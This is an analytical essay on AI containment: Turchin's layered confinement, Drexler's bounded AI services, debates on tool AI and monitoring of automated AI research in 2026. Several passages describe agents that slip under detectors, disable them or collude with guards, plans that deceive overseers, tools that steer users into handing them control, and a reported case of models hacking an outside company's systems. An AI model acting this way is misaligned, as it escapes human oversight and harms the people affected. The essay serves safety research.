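# Can narrow AI tools contain self-improving general agents?

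## What the question asks and what would count as containment

AI containment is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep a dangerous AI system from doing large-scale harm, whatever its goals. Alignment research, by contrast, tries to give the system acceptable goals. Researchers worry most about general agents, single systems that plan and act towards goals across most domains. They worry more if the agent can improve itself, because a safeguard that works today may not work against next month's version. One family of proposals relies on narrow systems, each competent in a limited range of tasks, which already play Go, drive taxis and translate documents. Some researchers hope that such systems can deliver most of the benefits people want from advanced AI and also guard against the general agents that somebody may build anyway.

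Guarding is the puzzling half of that hope, because it requires a weaker system to watch or block a stronger one. But a tool that is weaker than an agent in general can still be better at one task. A smoke alarm detects fire without understanding combustion. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) gives a similar example from nuclear power plants, where detectors register a rise in neutrons and trigger emergency rods that drop into the reactor before the reaction does any damage. The paper's counterpart for AI is a narrow "gatekeeper". Operators give the same task to several AI systems built on different principles. The gatekeeper, which need not be able to do the task itself, compares the answers and raises an alarm if one differs greatly from the others.

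The comparison with fire is limited because a capable agent, unlike smoke, could find the detectors, keep its activity below their threshold, or disable them. The tool's advantage therefore has to hold against an opponent that is trying to defeat it. Turchin thinks one such advantage exists because an agent cannot hide its plans before it has formed the plan to hide them, so for a moment anyone able to read its thoughts could see that plan. He allows that the moment might last a millisecond, and that most current neural networks do not reason in a form that outsiders can read.

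### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow when it works in one domain, when it does not act on its own, or when it is not very capable. These are separate properties, and inferring one from another causes much confusion.

Traditionally, "narrow" means limited in domain. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as the historical opposite of artificial general intelligence, and as a kind of system that a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure after a small change in context or specification. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is narrow in this sense.

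A limit on agency restricts what a system does with its competence. A chatbot without tools can answer questions on almost any subject, but a human has to carry out whatever it suggests. A system that returns results to its user and does not act in the world on its own is usually called tool AI. People have long disagreed about whether such systems stay that way.

A system of any breadth can have low capability, and engineers can lower it on purpose. Turchin discusses adding random noise to a network's weights so that long, complicated plans fail, while short answers remain usable when someone can check them, as with a mathematical proof.

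Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is the difficulty of the goals a system can pursue, and generality is the range of its tasks. Their ratings of four systems show that these properties are only weakly related.

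| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car ranks below ChatGPT-3.5 on generality and above it on the other three scales. Its domain is narrow, but it is a heavy vehicle that moves through traffic without a driver. None of the four scales measures how well a system performs within its domain, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a 2024 taxonomy by Morris and colleagues that does. It placed AlphaGo at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, and the far broader chat models of the time at the level of an unskilled person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools and surroundings its developers give it.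 A limit on agency may therefore come from the deployment rather than the model, in which case the next deployment can remove it.

Translation is the most useful case for thinking about guards. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) notes that a translation system turns one text into another and then stops, but would translate better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He argues that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not make such a system behave strategically, because optimising it for quality and efficiency directs all its computation to the translation. Drexler calls this kind of system an AI service. An entry on the forum LessWrong defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, with bounded resources, in bounded time.

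If he is right, a guard could know a lot about what agents do and still have no goals beyond its task. That would matter a lot, because a guard that knows little is easy to fool. But the argument is conceptual, and Dung and Mai (2025) take seriously the possibility that agency emerges naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, once a system is capable enough (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). They add that a superintelligent chatbot with no ability to act could still persuade people to give it that ability.

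A "narrow system" is limited in domain, "tool AI" is limited in agency, and a weaker system is limited in capability. A narrow system can still be very dangerous in the wrong position. Turchin gives the example of a nuclear warning system, which is dangerous because of what it is connected to, not because it is very intelligent.

### Improvement within one agent and improvement by an organisation

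Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve the systems or methods that produce better successors. The term covers two processes that would look quite different to a watchdog, a system meant to detect dangerous behaviour by another system and raise an alarm.

In the older picture, self-improvement happens inside a single agent. Turchin writes that the agent can acquire hardware, learn, rewrite its own code, build new AI systems or gather other resources. A confined agent that is not yet superintelligent needs methods that it is clever enough to invent and that observers will not notice, but the most effective methods tend to be conspicuous. For example, if it builds and runs a model of itself to test changes, its use of computation more than doubles, which a fairly simple monitor could detect. Turchin therefore treats preventing unlimited self-improvement as the main means of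 confinement and everything else as a fallback.

Drexler describes a research organisation in which different AI systems take over different parts of the work, such as design, training, testing and upgrades. Together they produce better systems without any of them rewriting itself. He regards this as the more direct route to very advanced AI and, on that basis, proposes keeping the whole process inside bounded services.

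Organisational improvement is harder for a watchdog to detect because no single machine suddenly doubles its workload. Each step resembles ordinary engineering, and the warning sign, if there is one, is the pace of the whole enterprise. Turchin makes a similar concession when he writes that most of his control measures work poorly against distributed systems, or against AI and people who work together as a "self-improving corporation".

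### Four meanings of "containment"

Containing a general agent can mean preventing anyone from building it, detecting it, restricting what it can do, or withstanding it once it is loose.

Prevention means restraining the people who might build the agent, because the agent does not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability while leaving current, safe applications available. Narrow tools could help police such a treaty. They would also make it easier to accept if they provided enough of the benefits people hoped to get from the forbidden systems.

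Detection produces only information. A monitoring tool helps contain an agent only if a person or mechanism can respond to its alarms, so its value depends on that response.

Restriction leaves the agent running but limits what it can do. The operators may cut its internet connection, reduce its output to short texts, or add a guardrail, which is a system that can block another system's action before it takes effect. These limits also make the agent less useful. Turchin remarks that a very effectively isolated AI might be good for little besides abstract mathematics.

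Defenders need to withstand an agent only if the other measures have failed or nobody tried them. Drexler argues that a world that already has extensive security resources at a superintelligent level need not be vulnerable when a hostile superintelligent agent appears later. The defenders in his scenario are at least as strong as the attacker, so this is a rather different claim from the one about smoke alarms.

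Evidence for one of these does not carry over to another. For example, a detector that never misses an agent in one company's data centre does not prevent anything in another company's.

### Why "it helps" falls short of assurance

A safeguard helps if it lowers the risk, and almost any sensible precaution does that. Assurance requires evidence strong enough to justify relying on the safeguard when its failure would be catastrophic. Containment proposals tend to move from claiming that safeguards help to claiming assurance by adding more precautions, and Turchin's paper illustrates how far that approach can go.

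He models AI confinement on the layered defences of a nuclear plant. The innermost layer is an inherently safe design. The second is monitoring and circuit breakers that stop the system when it turns against its operators or tries to improve itself. The third is isolation from the outside world, and the last is a set of remote measures for stopping an AI that has escaped. If four layers each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000.

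For AI he assumes much weaker protection. He takes about thirty measures (more than fifty in his abstract), supposes that each fails nine times in ten, and multiplies to get the chance that all of them fail, which is 0.9^30, or about 0.042. On paper, the thirty measures together contain the agent about 96 per cent of the time.

Turchin thinks many independent measures might contain an AI of roughly human level but not a superintelligence, so people should use them to prevent a superintelligence from emerging. He guesses that a system equal to ten people working together could be safe to operate and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences, though he calls the figure of ten a "rather intuitive bet". He also wants operators to ration the use of such a system. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding one is about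 90 per cent over 1,000 questions and 37 per cent over 10,000.

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the safeguards always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection. Turchin's thirty measures would fail nine times in ten if they always failed together.

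Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a single cause defeats every layer at once with probability *q*, and otherwise each of *n* layers fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of total failure is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ, which cannot fall below *q* however many layers are added. With ten layers, *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.05, the chance is 0.05 to nine decimal places, so an eleventh layer would make almost no difference.

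A more capable opponent plausibly raises that floor, because one ability, such as skill at deceiving people, can defeat many layers. Turchin reports a similar objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to multiplying small probabilities in general, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful optimiser gets through every stage or finds a way round them all. This seems to best explain why the same box could hold one agent and not another.

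Dung and Mai examine how much current alignment techniques share weaknesses by comparing seven techniques against seven ways of failing. They consider each technique's "safety tax", which is what developers give up by using it, usually performance. They judge that the widely used techniques with a low safety tax share almost all their weaknesses, while those with a high safety tax do not share these weaknesses. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument and call the analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring, so the analysis applies to watchdogs and guardrails only by analogy.

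Testing cannot easily supply the missing evidence. Turchin notes that evaluating a superintelligence always risks losing control of it, so the tests have to use weaker systems. Assurance about stronger systems then depends on extrapolating from those tests, even though systems get better at defeating the safeguard as they become more capable.

### Five questions for every proposal

The questions below come from no published source. They are a device for comparing proposals as different as a treaty and a proof checker.

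1. Is the tool competent at its task against a stronger opponent? Much depends on whether it is easier to check a piece of work than to produce it. Dung and Mai list the absence of such a gap among their failure modes, along with sudden jumps in capability that leave the checker a generation behind.

2. Does it cover all the routes? Turchin's box fits one program on one computer, and he says outright that it will not hold a swarm. It also does nothing about a rival project that never installs a box.

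3. Can the tool itself be trusted? A guard that is capable enough to be useful may have acquired aims of its own, or it may collude with the system it is supposed to watch.

4. Does it act in time? A warning that arrives after a millisecond's opportunity has closed is worthless. Slowness can defeat an alarm as well. Turchin borrows a story from the novelist Stanisław Lem in which an AI alters the composition of toothpaste so that human fertility falls over the long term. A detector built to catch a sudden revolt would stay silent throughout.

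5. Will it stay in place under competition? Dung and Mai offer the example of a rule that nobody may build anything beyond the AI of 2010. It would be perfectly safe, and too many developers would have too much to gain by ignoring it. Turchin expects a full confinement system to cost billions of dollars, and he worries that careful projects would lose ground to careless ones.

A tool that fails on one of these counts may still be useful, but it cannot give assurance unless something else compensates for the failure. How much each question matters also depends on the kind of containment. A treaty's success depends on its coverage and on whether governments comply, and hardly at all on outwitting a superintelligence. For a guardrail around a single powerful agent, the hard questions are whether the guardrail can judge actions it could not have planned and whether it is itself trustworthy.

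## Drexler's proposal to keep self-improvement inside bounded services

Most containment proposals assume that somebody will build a self-improving general agent. Drexler questions in his 2019 report whether anyone would need to. His model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), describes a world in which many bounded services can together do any task, including improving AI. If developers can get everything they want from such services, preventing dangerous agents becomes much easier, because people give up little by not building them.

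Drexler made a similar proposal earlier in his career. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, notes that he came from nanotechnology, where he had argued for atomically precise manufacturing rather than self-replicating nanomachines. In both fields, he wants to keep the productive capacity without building a self-contained system that makes more of itself.

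### From automated tasks to recursive improvement

Drexler describes AI research as a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs, and working on chips. None of these tasks requires the ability to do everything.

Drexler's argument needs only two premises: that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, and that the parts of AI research machines do not yet do are human tasks. It follows that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up AI research. One can doubt the first premise, but anyone who worries about superintelligence has more or less accepted it.

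Some of this had begun when Drexler wrote. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better neural network settings, network designs, and procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected research to depend on that kind of human insight for some time. Partial automation still matters, because if a program can test a researcher's idea in a day instead of a month, good ideas reach the next generation of tools sooner, and those tools can automate a little more of the research.

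The process is recursive because a system that builds AI systems is also a product of AI research. Suppose a search program finds a better kind of network, and engineers use that network in the next version of the program. The technology has improved itself in a loose sense, but no running program has rewritten its own code.

Drexler thinks people expect self-rewriting machines because they picture AI as being like a human, who learns and acts with the same brain. AI developers routinely separate the two. Each released version of a system can be fixed software, and the algorithm that trained it can stay in the laboratory. He compares the released system to a brilliant scientist who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent.

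This account of how AI could get better at building AI does not explain how a set of specialists could match a general agent, which can take on tasks nobody anticipated. Drexler's answer is a service that builds new services. It interprets the client's request, asks about anything unclear, proposes a design, builds and tests the system, and later monitors and upgrades it. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, the service builds a scan reader, which does not need to be able to build anything itself. Other services produce the building services, an apparent regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

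Because the collection of services can keep expanding to cover new tasks, it is as general as a general agent would be. Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence. A comprehensive set of services includes building agents, so agents can still exist in his model, as products that people may or may not order. Progress in AI does not depend on them.

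Some evidence supported Drexler's example of translation as a bounded task that benefits from wide knowledge. Google had trained a single network on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters (adjustable weights) than its model for one pair, about 278 million. The network performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers inside it, even when they were in different languages, so it seems to have represented meaning partly independently of any language. It still did nothing but translate, which is decent evidence that a system can have knowledge without agency, though this one was small by present standards and its task had an obvious end.

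### Why Drexler expects services to be safer

A system with a bounded goal has little use for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, known as convergent instrumental subgoals. They would try to survive, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. Even a narrow aim can lead to these subgoals. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking that a machine built to play the best possible chess could benefit from turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

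Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals that concern the future and have no limit in scope or time. A system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring a data centre next year. He also uses Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a superintelligence could have appalling goals, but Drexler points out that it equally allows a superintelligence whose only goal is to finish a small job.

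Drexler also expects optimisation to remove planning that a task does not need. If developers train a system for one task and penalise it for using computation and causing side effects, the training will tend to eliminate whatever does not help with the task, just as optimising a racing car for speed does not produce a vehicle that can carry a busload of passengers. He writes that components optimised in this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can strengthen the effect by setting the penalty for computation above its market price.

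This argument is good when applied to translators and vision systems, but much weaker when applied to a service whose task is strategy. That task includes modelling people and planning around them, so optimisation will improve those abilities.

Drexler separates development from application for a similar reason. A deployed translator doesn't need the machinery that builds translators, and a fixed product is easier to test before release than one that keeps changing. The system can still learn from experience. Self-driving cars, for example, send their data to a central developer, which trains a new version, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet.

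The separation also supports Drexler's claim that fast AI research need not reduce safety. He distinguishes participating in the research loop, which may slow it down, from guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and from monitoring it by watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of what it produces. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop and need not delay it. Drexler argues that basic research can therefore run quickly with little human participation, because its products are algorithms and components that have no direct effect on the world until someone builds an application with them.

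People can inspect what services send to each other even when they cannot understand what happens inside each one. A component cannot pass on information that it never had and could not infer. Developers can also supply an ability as an external service, so that a component has no reason to develop its own version and has to make a visible request each time it uses the ability. In Drexler's example of a system that organises food production, requests to food preparation and delivery services would be unremarkable, but a request to a service that deals with neurotoxin synthesis could trigger a warning.

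Such records would be very useful to a watchdog if the services were divided in a way people understand. Ngo points out that each service has to perform a specific, known task. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would qualify, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts that some danger would remain. A comprehensive set of services can build anything, so people could use it to build the kind of autonomous, self-modifying agent he considers unnecessary, and he accepts that services would make this easier. Because so many people want to create artificial general intelligence, he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

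Drexler's proposal does not contain agents built by laboratories that decline to adopt it. He relies on security services to deal with agents that appear anyway, which is a separate argument about defence.

Services could also empower people with bad aims. Drexler describes someone who gives a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to increase a reward, access to the internet and other AI services. Its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He is nearly as worried about services that please the people they harm, such as games that AI has made more addictive. A developer could cause this kind of harm for profit, without any hostile agent being involved.

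Drexler weakens his safety case most by accepting that a collection of coupled services might begin to behave like an agent although nobody intended it. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He calls for further study, and expects the problem to be easier than confining a self-modifying agent because the components are stable and developers can learn which configurations misbehave. That seems plausible, but he offers no test for whether a given collection has become an unsafe agent. Without one, his argument gives developers a reason to prefer services but does not assure them that a particular collection is safe.

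### A bounded planner with an unbounded plan

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why someone could not simply connect a few services and get a general agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of Drexler's report, answered that connecting bounded services in a straightforward way would not produce anything that optimises over the long term.

Shah gave an example with two services. A plan-maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan for some long task. A plan-executor takes a partly completed plan and carries out the next step. Each does a bounded job, and the combination is generally intelligent, but Shah claimed it would not have convergent instrumental subgoals.

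Dai asked him to suppose that someone requests a plan to cure cancer. A one-hour limit would not stop the planner from returning a plan that eliminates cancer by causing human extinction and that deceives anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had removed whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and optimised the planner to send its output straight to another machine.

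Shah agreed that his claim was wrong. He said the dangerous subgoals were still there, but "one level up". They now belonged to the plan that one service had produced and the other was carrying out, not to either service.

The example depends on an ambiguity in the word "bounded". An hour's limit bounds the computation that goes into a plan, but not the period over which the plan takes effect or the results by which it is judged. Drexler's argument about instrumental subgoals holds only if the results are bounded. A translation succeeds if the text is right, but a plan to cure cancer succeeds if cancer disappears years later, and money, influence and freedom from interference all help with that. If the executor can also call the planner again whenever circumstances change, a series of one-hour jobs can pursue the same goal for decades.

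Shah still claimed that the arrangement gives people more chances to intervene. The plan is a separate object, so a person can read it before anything happens, and a model trained to predict human approval can check whether it serves the right goal. An opaque agent may not produce anything comparable. Shah thought inspecting plans might become standard practice if it was easy enough. He also admitted that he could not say exactly why the problem seemed easier one level up, and that the arrangement did not clearly solve any major problem.

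Inspecting the plan creates an opportunity to block harmful steps. Whether this works depends on how well the checker can foresee what a step will do. A step that releases a harmful virus may look like gene therapy to a checker who knows less biology than the planner. It also depends on developers keeping the inspection in place, and Dai's developer had already removed it.

Drexler has a partial remedy for planners that manipulate their clients. Let *p* be the probability that the client accepts a piece of advice, *V* the expected value of the result if the client accepts it, and *V*₀ the expected value otherwise. A system optimised for results in the world will maximise

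*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀.

Whenever *V* is greater than *V*₀, the system can raise this total by making acceptance more likely, and misleading the client may be the easiest way to do that. Suppose *V* is 10 and *V*₀ is 0. The advice scores 5 if an honest presentation persuades the client half the time, and 9 if a misleading one persuades the client nine times in ten. Drexler proposes to score the advice only on *V*, the result if the client accepts. Both presentations then score 10, so the system gains nothing by misleading the client.

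The remedy does not cover Dai's example, because a plan that deceives hospitals or regulators after the client has accepted it may well have a higher *V*. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding plans that meet their objective perversely depends on how well the system generates and assesses options. He also expects commercial competition to favour advice that people find appealing, whether or not it is good.

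### The service that assigns the work

Drexler's fullest example of a planning system is one for engineering design. One component talks to the client, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and a library stores the results for later projects. Humans organise design work in much the same way.

The example is convincing partly because engineers already know how to divide up the work. For an unfamiliar task, something has to decide which services to use and how to combine them. Ngo thinks that an overseer service trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would probably also need arbitrarily long training episodes, because it has to carry out and monitor complicated plans. He accepts that developers could keep many of the other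 services bounded and short-sighted. But if the overseer has goals of its own, it can use all those services to pursue them, and the request it sends to each one may look reasonable on its own.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also consist of bounded services, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete. Ngo's general objection is that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can match a unified agent. He gives his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep updating it. He could not see how separate services for understanding ideas, writing essays and researching AI safety would share that impression.

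A human overseer would avoid the problem, and Drexler expects people to keep that role where the stakes are highest. He concedes that the need for speed will favour giving tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, to machines. Strategy allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. People can deliberate beforehand even about a strategy that calls for an immediate response, as decades of American nuclear planning show.

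Ngo is less confident. He sees no reason for a company to keep its chief executive once that person can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out. The services could then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. Both can imagine a company assembling a general agent out of services because each step saves time or money, and nothing in the design of the individual services prevents this.

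### How AI research became automated by 2026

AI companies have since started to measure how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work Claude at least "collaborates", meaning it does large portions of a task under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

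According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then examined how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

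When a company uses its own model to rate its model's contribution, the measurement is not independent. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" also depends on how closely people supervise, so a fairly small change in working habits could move many tasks across it. Still, a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error.

OpenAI made a similar claim in early September, announcing that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

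None of these figures measures how much faster research is going, and Anthropic observes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show this either. One benchmark tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but reproducing papers is only a small part of what laboratories do. Anthropic has so far found no sustained doubling of its pace of research.

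Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to explain how AI could take over so much work without doubling the pace. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's percentages were shares of working time. Even if the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time at all, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude doubled the speed of 90 per cent of the work, research would be about 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

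Much of this looks like the process Drexler described. Improvement is spread over an organisation and thousands of separate tasks, and people direct the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has sketched: progress stalls, efficiency keeps rising while humans retain control of the direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself in the second.

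Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor fully autonomously. That has not happened, but recursive self-improvement in the broader sense, which includes improvement by an organisation, is well under way.

Anthropic's monitoring also has something in common with Drexler's picture. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a human. None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss. Mint adds that the company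 designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which is close to the emergent behaviour that worried Drexler.

Human code review, by contrast, is participation in Drexler's sense. It happens inside the research loop and slows it down, so Anthropic has a practical reason to reduce it, which is the pressure Ngo expected. Drexler thought people could safely withdraw from the basic research loop, but he assumed specialised components whose work had no direct effect on the world.

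The agents that now do the research are not specialised in that way. Claude, for example, is a general model that works across hundreds of categories of task. Drexler expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task does not need, because they use resources. But a company that trains one model for many purposes pays to train its broad abilities once and then uses them everywhere. An agent that is fixing a bug in a training program may also know how to find security holes and write persuasive messages. Controlling what information reaches the agent is less effective when it has already learned so much in training, and its requests to other services reveal less when it can do most things itself.

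The assumption that research stays separate from the world has also failed at least once. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI disclosed the pause in an early September update on its efforts to automate research. It was only testing the models at the time and had not sent them to Hugging Face for any task.

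## Whether tool AI stays tool AI, judged by the record from 2012 to 2026

Using tools to contain agents only works if developers keep building tools. If a system that only answers questions earns less or learns less than one that acts, developers will replace it, and safety arguments about the tool will no longer apply to what people use. People have argued since 2012 about whether this would happen, long enough to check some of their predictions.

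### Karnofsky's planner that only reports

Karnofsky (2012) argued for tool AI while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute, later renamed MIRI, wanted to learn how to give a superintelligent agent goals that people could accept. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer option, and he gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It isn't maximising anything that it could increase by tricking the driver.

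Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can write the calculation separately, they can leave out the instructions for carrying out the action. He believed this was possible with nearly all existing software and thought it should be the default picture of general AI as well.

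In reply to objections, Karnofsky argued that a tool could take part in self-improvement if the process ended after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. If it needed more data, it could tell people what to collect and why. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This reply concedes a lot, because somebody would have to make developers who prefer agents build tools instead.

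Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, objects in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the phrase "calculate the best action" leaves out most of the difficulty. No planner can check every possible action, so it has to take shortcuts, and its answers depend on those shortcuts as well as on the stated goal. In his example, researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could do better than those researchers would have to be capable of original research and of writing its own code, abilities well beyond what the word "tool" suggests.

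Explaining the answer is also difficult. Deep Blue could recommend a chess move, but its reason was a search through billions of positions. Yudkowsky imagines a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, though people cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the planner for accurate explanations can also go wrong. In a commenter's example that he cites, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. His death makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

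Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, now predicts the structures of many proteins well, so people could use it to check that part of the planner's claim in the protein example. But a narrow checker can be very good at one step of a plan and no help with the next, and people would still need experiments to find out whether the protein cured anyone.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People forget about software like this and notice the programs that prompt them for input.

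In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once suspected AI experts seemed unworried because of the distinction between tools and agents. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that no group of experts had examined the risks and found a good answer. He gave technical reasons as well in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its results. He still thought tools had some potential, but his original proposal had relied on programmers being able to separate the planning step from the rest of the system, and that step is not labeled in a trained network.

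### Gwern on why agents displace tools

Even developers who can build good tools may not keep using them. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more money than tools and become more intelligent.

The economic claim starts with the delay caused by having a person approve each action. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Customers also tend to want the result more than the advice. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and a car can drive them there so they don't have to follow the directions.

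Human approval can eventually make decisions worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

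Chess players could see that they were making things worse because every game produced a result. A person who approves an AI system's actions to prevent a rare catastrophe gets no such feedback. Years without an accident look the same whether that person is essential or useless, while their salary and the delays they cause are always visible. Competition may therefore remove human approval even where it still matters. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow this change, but expects the competitive pressure to continue.

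More surprisingly, Gwern argues that the best agent must be at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. Where actions help, the agent does better. The argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is useless and looking far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

Researchers can learn more from an experiment by adjusting it as results come in. In a trial of several treatments, a fixed design gives each treatment the same number of patients, while an adaptive design assigns more patients to the treatments whose effects are still hard to estimate. Gwern reports that adaptive designs can improve on even allocation by 50 per cent or more. AI systems can similarly benefit from choosing which examples to learn from, how long to compute, and which experiments to run.

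This is a good argument for letting systems make choices, but some of the choices involve very little agency. Gwern includes attention mechanisms, which let a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. A translator that uses one still affects only its translation. Running experiments, however, requires someone to act in the world. A tool could propose experiments for people to run, but it would then learn only as fast as they could run them, and the economic pressure to remove those people would return.

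The argument also does not establish that a general agent beats a specialist given the same amount of computation. Learning when to act, and learning about many other subjects, takes computation that a specialist can use for its own task. Only comparisons of actual systems can settle whether the breadth is worth the computation it takes.

### A tool whose best plan is an agent

Tools could also produce agents through the advice they give. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers what happens when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. A plan that puts the tool in charge will probably beat one that relies on slower, less capable people. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the case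 for this plan gets stronger as the tool gets smarter.

This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might instead lead the user to consult the tool at every step and always follow its advice, which would have the same effect. *Tools versus agents* notes that even an AI without preferences can produce plans that favour using it again in particular ways.

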